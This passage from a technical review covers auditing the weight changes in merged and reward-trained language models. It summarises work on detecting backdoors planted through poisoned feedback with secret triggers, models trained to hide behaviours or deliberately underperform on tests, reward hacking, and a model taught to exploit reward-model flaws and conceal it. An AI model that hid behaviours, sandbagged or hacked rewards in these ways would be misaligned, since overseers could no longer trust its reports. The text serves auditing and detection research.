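| 1, 0 | −8.26 | none | 7.28 |
| 2, −1 | −11.96 | 3.70 | 7.45 |
| 3, −2 | −13.47 | 5.21 | 8.59 |
| 4, −3 | −13.78 | 5.52 | 8.68 |
| 5, −4 | −14.88 | 6.62 | 7.49 |

More than half of the fall in harmlessness came with the first step. Helpfulness improved until the coefficients reached 4 and −3 and then dropped, so mixing predictions also works only up to a point.

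The geometry helps explain the difference. If the two deltas are perpendicular and equally long, 5τ₁ − 4τ₂ is √41, or about 6.4, times as long as either of them, while their equal average is about 0.7 times as long. The interactions that the first-order approximation leaves out grow with the square of the length, so they would be roughly eighty times larger for 5τ₁ − 4τ₂ than for the average. Neither training run tested the network near the weights that 5τ₁ − 4τ₂ produces.

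Mixing predictions runs each model with its trained weights and preserves whatever the models agree on. If both models give a nonsensical word a log-probability of −20, the mixture gives it 5 × (−20) − 4 × (−20) = −20 before rescaling. Averaging the weights doesn't guarantee this, because the effects of the enlarged weight differences pass through every layer before they reach the output.

A result at a large negative coefficient is therefore weak evidence of what a delta does at the coefficients a soup uses. The repeated word doesn't show that the safety delta has no causal effect on safety, just as gradient ascent's perfect score didn't show that it had removed toxicity cleanly. Subtraction is most informative when the coefficient is small and the model still works on validation data. An auditor of a rewarded soup can usually avoid the problem by setting the delta's coefficient to zero,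 which keeps the model between the shared start and the merge.

### Taking a delta out of a finished merge

Researchers in machine unlearning study removal more directly, usually to delete the influence of some training data, for instance when a person withdraws consent. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) use merging to make deletion exact, meaning that the resulting model has the same weights as one that never trained on the data. They fine-tune a separate copy for each user or document, add up the deltas and throw the copies away. When someone requests deletion, they retrain that copy and subtract its delta.

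If the developer averaged N deltas to get m, the average without delta τᵤ is

(N·m − τᵤ) / (N − 1)

If three fine-tuned models change a weight by 0.12, −0.02 and 0.05, the changes sum to 0.15 and average 0.05. Removing the first change leaves an average of (0.15 − 0.12)/2 = 0.015.

When Kuo and colleagues deleted all 500 users of a Twitter dataset, the method used 250 times less computation than retraining on the remaining data. This is about what one would expect if the users were deleted one at a time. Retraining would use data from 499 users after the first deletion, 498 after the second and so on, an average of about 250 per deletion, whereas merging needs data from only one user each time.

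However, saving the adapter is much easier than repeating the run to recover the delta. The repeat run needs the shared starting weights and the data that the model should forget. It must also reproduce the original delta exactly, which requires the same random seed, deterministic low-level operations, and the same software and hardware. Repeating a reinforcement learning run would require even more, because the policy generates its own training text. The developer would also need the original reward model, and every sampled summary would have to match the original.

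Plain merging worked poorly with hundreds of copies, so Kuo and colleagues gave each copy a mask that marks the weights its training changed. Before training, they draw a random sign for every weight and let the copies move the weight only in that direction, which keeps the deltas from cancelling. At run time, the model applies the current user's mask to the merged delta. Accuracy improved by 5% to 80% over plain merging in tests with up to 2,500 models. A mask takes one bit per weight instead of 32, but 2,500 masks still need as much space as about 78 full models. Masks would be little help in a rewarded soup, where all the rewards are supposed to act on the same summary, so there is no single mask to apply.

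Subtracting the completeness delta gives exactly the weights the model would have had without completeness training. That model may still mention arrests, because the faithfulness delta also makes this more likely. The measured effect of any removal therefore depends on which other deltas are present. The subtraction is exact only if the runs shared no information. In the iterative soups of Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, the runs share information after the first merge, so subtracting one reward's deltas doesn't give the model that would have existed without that reward.

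### Estimating a delta that nobody kept

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, try to do without a separate delta altogether. They start with one model trained on everything and estimate the part of its delta to remove. First they run the model on examples of what it should forget and what it should keep, and record the inputs that reach each layer. At each layer, a small set of directions Q_F summarises the inputs to forget, and another set Q_R summarises the inputs to keep. The method then looks for a change τ_F that meets three aims: it should match the model's delta on the inputs to forget, have little effect on the inputs to keep, and be small. With weights λ and γ on the last two aims, the best answer is

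τ_F = τₘ Q_F ((1 + γ)I + λCCᵀ)⁻¹ Q_Fᵀ, with C = Q_Fᵀ Q_R

where τₘ is the whole delta and I is the identity matrix. The matrix C measures how much the two sets of inputs overlap.

Tang and colleagues mainly tested removing whole classes from image classifiers. On a score that combines forgetting with retention, *UNMERGE* beat a baseline of similar speed by up to about 24%, and stronger baselines, which took about five times as long, by up to about 18%. They also ran a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-3B. They warn that the method can't remove a random selection of training examples, because those examples use the same directions as the rest.

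For two rewards trained on the same prompts, the formula shows what would go wrong. If the inputs to forget and to keep span the same directions, CCᵀ is the identity, and the estimate becomes

τ_F = τₘ Q_F Q_Fᵀ / (1 + γ + λ)

This is a scaled-down copy of everything the model learned on those prompts, including the effects of both rewards, so subtracting it would weaken completeness and faithfulness together. An auditor might do better with inputs that include the answers, comparing summaries that one reward favours with summaries that the other favours. The two sets would have to differ enough inside the network, though. Even then, τ_F would only be a change that has the desired effect. Tang and colleagues say they don't assume it equals a delta from separate training.

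The removal methods ask for quite different things:

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the model she edits |
|---|---|
| Subtract a stored delta | The delta, and data for choosing its coefficient |
| Subtract only its unshared part | The delta and a collection of other deltas from the same start |
| Retrain the delta, then subtract it | The shared start, the original data, and the exact training set-up |
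| Estimate the delta from activations | The shared start, and separable examples of what to forget and keep |

A developer who keeps one adapter per reward avoids the last two rows.

### A control for changes the reward didn't ask for

Keeping the adapters doesn't solve the problem of the common change s. Fine-tuning with a reward also involves a particular set of prompts, a length limit, a KL penalty and the quirks of the algorithm, all of which can affect the weights. A random vector, the control in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, rules out the possibility that any change of the same size would have the same effect. But it doesn't imitate training, so it can't show what the training procedure does apart from the reward.

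Subtracting one delta from another is a better way to cancel the changes they share. Ilharco and colleagues did this in their sentiment analogies. They subtracted the language-modelling delta for Amazon from the one for Yelp, which should remove the changes that language modelling causes in both and leave what distinguishes the two kinds of text. Adding this difference to an Amazon sentiment delta raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9% in the smallest T5 model, but only from 95.0% to 95.1% in the largest.

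A developer could train one copy to raise a reward and another to lower it. If the deltas were s + u and s − u, half their difference would be u and half their sum would be s. Real training is unlikely to be this symmetrical, since there may be many more ways to write a bad summary than a good one. Subtracting the faithfulness delta from the completeness delta would also cancel s, but an auditor couldn't tell whether an effect of the result, u₁ − u₂, comes from more completeness or less faithfulness.

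The most direct control is a weight change trained in the same way on a reward that contains no information about the answers. The developer could score several summaries of each article with the real reward model, then shuffle the scores among them before every update. This keeps the typical size and spread of the rewards but breaks their connection with the text. In the ideal theory, such a run changes nothing, because every summary of an article has the same expected reward and moving the policy away from the shared start can only worsen the training objective. Any consistent change in the trained model must therefore come from the training procedure.

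A constant reward would be a worse control, particularly with GRPO, which gets no learning signal from equal rewards. The control would therefore miss any effects GRPO has when rewards differ.

Suppose that 10% of the shared start's summaries mention arrests, and that this rises to 30% after adding the completeness delta and to 22% after adding the shuffled-reward delta. The auditor can then credit completeness with only about 8 of the 20 added points, because the control alone adds 12. She should train several control copies with different random seeds, because a single shuffled run may drift by chance. She should also use the same coefficient, number of steps and KL penalty for all of them.

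This control separates the effect of the reward from the effect of being trained, but it can't separate the quality the developer wanted from other features that the reward model scores highly. If the completeness reward is higher for long summaries, shuffling removes that preference too, so the comparison attributes the extra length to the completeness reward. That is correct, but the label "completeness" is then misleading. To detect this, the developer could train another copy on length alone and compare its effects with those of the completeness delta. None of the experiments on rewarded soups described here includes either control, so their results are stronger evidence that a delta raises its reward than that a particular habit came from that reward.

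### What the transparency claim covers

When Rame and colleagues say that rewarded soups make alignment more transparent, they are mostly talking about who chooses the trade-off between rewards, not making a claim about causes. If developers fix the trade-off before training, engineers have to guess what users will want, and according to the paper such choices are often poorly documented. With a rewarded soup, the user decides, and the coefficient is an explicit record of the choice.

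A coefficient of 0.7 on completeness doesn't mean that completeness training produced 70% of anything in the summary. It also doesn't show whether a habit comes from the reward, the training procedure or the shared starting weights. The paper sensibly suggests limiting personalisation by using weights trained on "carefully inspected rewards", but inspecting a reward before training can't reveal what else the training will change. An auditor would need a removal test with a suitable control to find that out.

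## Experiments that read what a weight change contains

A removal test starts from a behaviour the auditor already suspects. For example, she has to think of counting arrests before she can find out whether the completeness delta puts them into summaries. If she can read the delta itself, she can use what she finds to decide what to test. Since 2025, researchers have built several methods for reading weight changes. To check a method, they apply it to models whose training they know, hide the training data from the investigator, and compare the investigator's description with the actual training.

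### Activation differences on unrelated text

After each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a starting model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the starting model's activation halfway through the network from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the passages. The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference is a change that the model carries into unrelated text.

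The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, makes an average difference readable in two ways. The first inserts the difference into the model at the end of a prompt that repeats words in pairs, which tends to make the model name whatever the difference represents. The second, steering, adds a scaled-up copy of the difference to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary prompts. For example, a steered model that had been fine-tuned to express a love of cats began to write about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista.

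The 33 test models came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for instance about how to bake a cake, from invented documents. Six had learned from harmful advice, six played a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Between 20% and 80% of the twenty words that the lens ranked highest were relevant to the training.

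Minder and colleagues then gave the words and the steered answers to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send its own prompts to both models. A second language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, while a 4 required details.

| What the agent had | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
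| The lens and no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| The lens and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No lens and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens therefore more than doubled success on the broad objective and raised success on details about thirtyfold. The thirtyfold figure is sensitive to small changes because the success rate without the lens was almost zero. With the lens, the agent worked out the details of thirty per cent of the 33 models, or about ten. If it had worked out the details of one model without the lens, the ratio would have been ten.

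The method needs the internal activations of both models but none of the training data, so an auditor with the shared starting model and an unlabelled weight change could use it. Whether it would work depends on why the traces exist. Minder and colleagues attribute them to overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by representing baking all the time. In three models, they replaced the activation along the difference direction with the starting model's value. All three became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

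If so, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding 4,000 unrelated passages to 40,000 training documents reduced it markedly. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was above 2. The added passages sometimes also interfered with learning. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with the first 4,000 passages but learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

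### Which tokens became more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with diluted training by comparing the models' logits. They ran both models on 1,000 passages of web text. At each of the first 30 tokens of each passage, they listed the 100 possible next tokens whose logits rose most in fine-tuning, then counted how often each token appeared in the lists. The logit difference is related to the log-ratio but is computed token by token, and the auditor doesn't have to write answers to compare. She also doesn't need access to the models' internals, and she can see changes in tokens that are still too improbable for the model to write.

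On a 1.7-billion-weight model that had learned the false cake facts, this method beat the Activation Difference Lens on both the relevance of the tokens and the agent's grades. It did so at every mixture, from no unrelated text to twice as much unrelated text as training text. The comparison covers only one topic and one base model, so the size of the advantage might differ elsewhere.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had taught 52 false claims about which responses reward models score highly. One claim is that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it is out of place. The model had learned to act on these claims and to hide them. In a single pass over web text, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "decimal". The tokens they found depended on the text used. Multilingual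 text brought up colour words, which match a claim about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matches a claim about how to write probabilities.

A list of tokens is still hard to read as a record of what the model learned. "Chocolate" suggests that the model learned something about chocolate, but the auditor can't tell whether it now adds chocolate to recipes or only discusses it more. The claim behind "Kotlin" is that reward models penalise one feature of that programming language, but the word alone wouldn't lead her to the feature. She would have to ask the model for Kotlin code and compare it with code from the shared starting model.

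### Asking the model what changed

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe its own delta in sentences, which are more useful than tokens. In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, they first make thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model and write down what each copy learned. They then train a single extra adapter that, when attached to any of the copies, makes that copy answer a fixed question with the right description. Finally, they attach the adapter to a copy that wasn't used to train it and ask the same question.

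For the first test they made 4,760 rank-1 deltas. Each made the model bring up one topic, such as American basketball, but only if the user's message began with a particular code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?" On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers averaged 4.76. Without the adapter, answers to the same question averaged 1.21. Another language model, which guessed the topic from answers to twenty ordinary questions, averaged 1.38. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, the adapter still scored 4.66, although its training had included no such triggers. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who knew the trigger and used it in twenty questions.

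In the second test, each of 8,860 deltas came from fine-tuning on 100 invented news stories that elaborated on one headline. The headline itself was not in the training data, and the adapter had to make the model state it. This worked better than asking the model directly or summarising a story that the fine-tuned model wrote.

The adapters transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for headlines, and the reverse was also true. Adapters trained on rank-1 deltas could read deltas of higher rank, and they worked well on full fine-tuning in one model of four billion weights but less well in another. Because of the poor transfer between tasks, an auditor of rewards would probably need labelled examples of reward-trained deltas from the same starting model, and making thousands of those would take thousands of reinforcement learning runs.

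In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved transfer with larger models and more varied examples. They used fewer than 700 labelled models, from up to eight categories of behaviour, and added a second stage of training that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. An agent with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

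The adapter's answers also sometimes describe behaviours that the model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33.0% of its answers mentioned such underperformance. So did 15.8% of its answers about models with other hidden behaviours. One such answer is therefore weak evidence, and the auditor would need to compare how often such answers come up across many models.

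In all these tests, the correct answer was something researchers had planted. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) object that harmful changes are often side effects. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and used 1,523 safety prompts to measure how each differed from its starting model. They then trained an adapter to describe the differences in 13 categories, such as help with cyberattacks. Their adapter processes the delta's contribution to each layer separately from the starting model's own output. On average it did better than the standard design, including on unfamiliar models and categories.

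This comes closer to what an auditor of rewards needs, because a reward can also produce habits nobody asked for. But the labels still came from safety tests chosen beforehand. If training a model for completeness made it mention arrests more often, none of those labels would describe that change.

Existing natural-language autoencoders, which describe ordinary activations in words, might avoid the need for labelled deltas. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that differences between two models' activations are probably unlike the autoencoders' training data, because subtraction removes the component that all of a model's activations share. The paper therefore experiments with training the autoencoders further on differences.

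### Taking the weight change apart

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights themselves. They apply the singular value decomposition to the change in a weight matrix, which splits it into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Piece i responds to one pattern, vᵢ, in the layer's input and adds one direction, uᵢ, to the layer's output, with strength σᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the twenty strongest pieces from each of two matrices in every layer, assuming that the strongest pieces correspond to the main new behaviours.

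To interpret the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran each fine-tuned model on a million transcripts of conversations with chat assistants. For every direction, they picked the ten transcripts whose activations pointed most strongly along it and the ten that pointed most strongly the other way, and had GPT-5.1 summarise in at most ten words what these had in common. The method requires both sets of weights and text in which the behaviour shows up, but none of the training data. They acknowledge that a backdoor will go unnoticed if none of the transcripts contains its trigger.

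The audit compared three released instruction-following models with their base models. The table gives the share of directions whose summary contains a given keyword.

| Keyword in the summary | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Maths or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Midjourney, an image generator | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

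Qwen's emoji directions led to the discovery that it uses emojis more often than OLMo or Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of emoji directions is only a rough guide to how often a model uses emojis, because OLMo has no more of them than Llama but used emojis about four times as often.

OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the directions against 3,000 sampled examples. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data but produced three directions, while political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% and produced none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that including data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, and recommend testing the behaviour itself. But the comparison can't rule out that the method misses some changes.

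Even a correct audit of a released model doesn't show which stage of training caused a change, because the difference between the base model and the released version combines supervised fine-tuning with any preference or reward training that followed. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) notes this problem with public pairs of models, and therefore adds controlled runs that vary supervised tuning and reward optimisation separately. The developer of a rewarded soup can more easily trace a change to its source, because each delta in the soup comes from a single training run with a known starting point.

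### Reading the data and reading the reward

In most of these tests, an investigator uses the weight change to find out what was in a fixed set of training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the behaviour, so knowing what they were about tells the investigator most of what the model was trained to do. In reinforcement learning, the reward only determines which of the policy's own answers become more likely, so the subject of the text may be much easier to identify from the weight change than the reward.

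Suppose the auditor has two unlabelled adapters from the Reuters experiment, and the Activation Difference Lens gives her the words "news" and "summary" for both. Those words would correctly describe the training data, but they would not help her decide which adapter came from the completeness reward, because both runs used the same articles. The lens finds what all the training examples have in common, which here would largely be the common change s, not the part each reward added.

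She could cancel most of s by comparing the two reward-specific models directly, as she could by subtracting one delta from the other. The remaining tokens or activation directions would mainly reflect the difference between the rewards. None of the papers on these methods reports this comparison for two rewards.

Identifying a model's habits correctly doesn't necessarily reveal the reward either. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a model with the same 52 false claims about reward models. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the resulting behaviours, compared with only 2 without it. But its descriptions never mentioned the purpose that connected the behaviours, which was to score well with reward models. The adapter had been trained on examples with one behaviour each, so it may not have learned to identify a common cause. The model's developers had also trained it on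 documents, demonstrations and preference pairs, without reinforcement learning against a reward model. The test therefore shows that this kind of adapter can miss an objective, but it didn't use a reward-trained delta.

Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that was never rewarded. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents in a game whose reward included 0.02 points for each message they sent in certain phases. An agent learned to send duplicate messages, but it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. An auditor who correctly read "writes duplicate diary entries" from the weights would be wrong to conclude that somebody had rewarded it.

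Conversely, a reward can change something that the model's answers don't show. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), the way researchers assigned rewards affected how quickly a model learned from later training. Correcting two models with the same test scores could take different amounts of further training. Lists of tokens would be unlikely to reveal this difference. The paper recommends a short trial run, or a forecast from the weights, to detect it.

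### What has been tried on reward-trained models

*Watch the Weights* is the closest test of weight reading after reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan examined models with ordinary fine-tuning and five models that other researchers had trained with PPO on poisoned human feedback. The PPO models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The method records the normal range of activations along each singular direction and flags any input that falls outside it. It caught 99.8% of the answers to prompts with the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. A simpler baseline, which measured only the change in the activations' size, caught between 12% and 97% depending on the model, with a false positive rate of 2%.

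So the strongest directions in a PPO delta can contain usable information about what the training taught. But a secret trigger is unusually easy to find. It appears in few prompts and moves the activations to values they rarely take, so a method that flags unusual inputs suits it well. Completeness training affects the summary of every article, so no prompt would stand out, and the auditor would have to interpret the directions from their highest-scoring transcripts instead. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for the released models but did not report it for the PPO models.

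*The Weight of Silence* (2026) gives some reason to think that singular directions are useful for reading reward-trained deltas. After GRPO training of a chess model, 89% of the largest single weight change lay in one singular direction, though the training used an adapter, which itself favours simple changes. The paper also compared two training recipes with the same reward. The changes were partly shared through most of the network but specific to the recipe in the layers nearest the output. A direction found in one reward-trained delta may therefore come from the recipe, so the auditor would want to see it in a second run with different settings before attributing it to the reward.

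Beigi and colleagues come closest to reading a reward, though they don't look at the policy's weights. They recover a reward network from samples of text, then break its score into parts. Because the network's last layer is linear, the score is a weighted sum of the activations before it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, so the score becomes a sum of feature contributions. They interpret each feature by looking at the answers that activate it most, which might show that long answers gain points whatever they contain.

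They used this to look for reward hacking, where a model raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Given a small set of hacked answers, they marked every feature whose contribution to those answers was positive and more than two standard deviations above normal, then used the marked features to give answers a hacking score. In a random pair of one hacked and one clean answer, the hacked one scored higher 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for a threshold on the reward itself. The tests covered excessive length, excessive refusal and an artificial case of over-optimisation, all of which the researchers knew about in advance. Without examples of hacking, an auditor could still read the list of features but would have to judge which ones are flaws.

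### Reading an average

Beigi and colleagues' method, applied to a merged model, would recover features of the weighted sum of the rewards but would not show which reward had favoured each feature. The other methods have a similar problem, but some results suggest that parts of a mixture can still be read.

Kocher and colleagues tried to separate two subjects in a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code. They arranged the logit increases in a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the table as a product WH, where each row of H is a group of tokens and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words, along with "Cake". A third consisted almost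 entirely of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents.

The method can separate subjects because they appear in different proportions in different places. If the logit effects of two deltas add up, a merged model's table is roughly the weighted sum of the separate tables, and the method might still separate a delta about cakes from one about code. It is less likely to separate two rewards for summaries, since both act whenever the model summarises. If the tokens they favour always rise together, the factorisation will put them in the same group. The table also leaves out every logit that fell. Faithfulness training may work mostly by making unsupported claims less likely, in which case the table would show only the tokens that replaced them.

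Such indirect traces can be enough. Kocher and colleagues also examined a model that had learned never to say "smile", and their token list for it included "photos" and "selfies".

A result from Minder and colleagues bears on whether one weight change can be read when it is combined with another. They compared chat models fine-tuned on false facts with the base models from before chat training, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The trace of the false facts was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. This is encouraging for reading a delta on a narrow subject after averaging. However, the false facts were trained last and at full strength, whereas an equal average of two models halves each delta.

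Averaging the deltas can blend their singular directions. Suppose that each of two rewards changes a matrix by one piece of the same strength, that the pieces respond to perpendicular input patterns, and that their output directions u₁ and u₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The strongest output direction of the average is then proportional to u₁ + u₂ and the next to u₁ − u₂, with strengths in a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. An auditor who interpreted the strongest direction would see what the rewards have in common, and neither direction would belong to a single reward. If u₁ and u₂ were perpendicular and the pieces had different strengths, singular value decomposition would recover each reward's direction.

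None of these papers reads reward-specific deltas separately and then reads their average. No such experiment seems to have been published, though it would not be difficult to run. A developer could train three adapters from the same starting model, one on a completeness reward, one on a faithfulness reward and one on shuffled scores, then remove the labels. An agent with the reading tools would match each adapter to its description. The developer would then average the first two adapters and ask the agent to describe both rewards from the result. Guessing would match all three adapters correctly one time in six, so the developer would need to repeat the experiment with several random seeds and several pairs of rewards. If the agent couldn't tell the separate adapters apart, its failure to describe the average would not be evidence that averaging removed anything.

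## Which weights each reward changes, and what survives averaging

An auditor who can't interpret a delta can still look at which weights it changes. If completeness training and faithfulness training altered separate sets of weights, a changed weight's position would show which reward had changed it, even after averaging. Several recent papers find that reinforcement learning changes only a minority of a model's weights, so separate sets seem possible.

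### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released language models with the checkpoints from which their reinforcement learning started, across seven training algorithms including PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning had changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were scattered across almost every layer and matrix.

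These deltas are sparse, but their average rank was above 99% of the maximum. A sparse matrix can have full rank. In a square matrix of width 4,096, for example, changing only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal, or 0.02% of the total, produces a full-rank delta. By contrast, the product BA in a LoRA adapter of rank 8 usually changes every weight in the matrix, but in only eight independent directions. Rame and colleagues trained their language models with LoRA, so two of their deltas would normally both change every weight in the adapted matrices. Two deltas could therefore change separate weights mainly when developers fine-tune the full model.

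Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a delta's sparsity depends mainly on whether the training text resembles what the model already writes. A sparse delta therefore doesn't prove that a reward produced it. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference to sparsity.

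Rounding also hides many changes. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits. Just above 0.5, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart, so a weight of 0.5 that should rise by 0.001 stays at 0.5. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), updates smaller than about 1/256 of the weight disappear this way. Training software often also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy. In one GRPO run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of the weights in that copy stayed unchanged after an update.

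The number of weights counted as changed also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. But a weight of 0.001 can move to the next bfloat16 value, about 0.0000076 away, and still count as unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same fixed tolerance and found that training had changed 23% of the weights in the mathematics model DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight and found 46%. So when only one reward seems to have changed a weight, the other may have changed it too, but by too little to count.

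### Different training, same places

If the positions of the changed weights were a good sign of a run's objective, runs with different training data should change different weights. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of runs from the same starting model. The table gives the share of weights changed in one run that also changed in the other.

| What differed between the runs | Observed overlap | Expected by chance |
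|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% |

The percentages are hard to compare directly because a run that changes more weights overlaps more with any other run. The correlation between the two maps of changed weights corrects for this. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 0.38 for different seeds, 0.26 for different data, and 0.33 when seed, data and algorithm all differed. The last pair used a different starting model from the other pairs, so the order of these values may not mean much. Still, changing the data and algorithm didn't come close to removing the overlap.

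Zhu and colleagues found the same in five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model on different data and with different algorithms. In each matrix they examined in the 13th layer, of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, 55% to 60% on average changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the same rows and columns across runs. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the starting weights in a way that left the model's behaviour unchanged. Which weights change therefore depends heavily on how the starting model stores what it has learned.

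For the auditor, which weights a delta changes is therefore weak evidence of its objective. An unlabelled delta might change many of the same weights as a known completeness delta, but a faithfulness delta from the same shared start would probably do so too, particularly if both runs used the same articles. The most useful comparison for her would change only the reward and keep the data, algorithm and seed fixed, which none of the comparisons above does.

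### Same places, different directions

She might do better to compare the values of the changes, because two deltas can alter the same weights and still be orthogonal. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both change the first two weights but have a cosine similarity of zero.

Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of mathematics models trained on automatically checked answers, one pair with 1.5 billion weights and the other with 7 billion. In both pairs, the two deltas were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. A low cosine similarity between an unlabelled delta and the known completeness delta therefore wouldn't rule out that the unlabelled one came from a completeness reward. But the models came from separate projects with different training recipes, so two runs that differed only in their seed might be more alike.

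Wu and colleagues also merged the two 7-billion-weight models and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With every standard merging method they tried, the merged model scored below the average of the two original models, while merging two supervised models improved on their average. This is a concern for rewarded soups because a merge that scores below the average fails the test of linear mode connectivity, even though both models had learned mathematics. Halving each delta can't fully explain the low score, because if half of each delta produced half of its gain and the gains added up, the merged model would match the average. Either the changes also interact, or half a delta produces less than half of its gain.

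Wu and colleagues attribute poor merging to the sparse, perpendicular changes. They propose a merging method that resolves conflicts in favour of the more sensitive weights, and report much better results on mathematics and code. But near-perpendicular changes don't always merge badly, since they may have independent effects. Rame and colleagues used LoRA and a brief PPO run for each reward, and the fronts they measured passed the same connectivity test.

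### Signal dilution

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines sparse deltas from three released agents, which are language models trained to carry out multi-step tasks. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One writes code, one calls software tools, and one answers questions about documents too long to read at once. The last column below shows the share of unique changes expected if the set of weights changed in each agent were independent of the sets changed in the others.

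| Agent | Weights changed | Changed weights unique to the agent | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 44% |
| Memory | 54.3% | 47.5% | 52% |

All three agents have fewer unique changes than they would if their changed weights had been selected independently, which fits the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found. The coding agent shares nearly all its changed weights with at least one other agent. When Yuan and colleagues added two more agents to the comparison, the unique share fell to 26.1% for tool use and 21.9% for memory. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from one delta which changes are unique, because that depends on the other deltas in the collection.

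Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary averaging shrinks unique changes the most. Averaging preserves what all the deltas share and shrinks the rest, as in the earlier example of a change common to two rewards. With N deltas, a unique change keeps 1/N of its size, an effect the paper calls signal dilution.

To test whether this matters, they added only an agent's unique changes to the shared starting weights. This clearly improved performance on the agent's own tasks and barely hurt performance on the others. When they scaled the same changes down to one third, most of the benefit disappeared.

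Dilution is easy to reverse and doesn't erase anything by itself. A developer who knows that a change is unique can multiply it by three. She can also add the deltas instead of averaging them, although changes that several agents share may then become too large. In a rewarded soup, some dilution is intentional. A user who chooses a coefficient of 0.2 for faithfulness wants that delta scaled down, and keeping its unique changes at full strength would partly override that choice.

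### Reinforced Agent Merging

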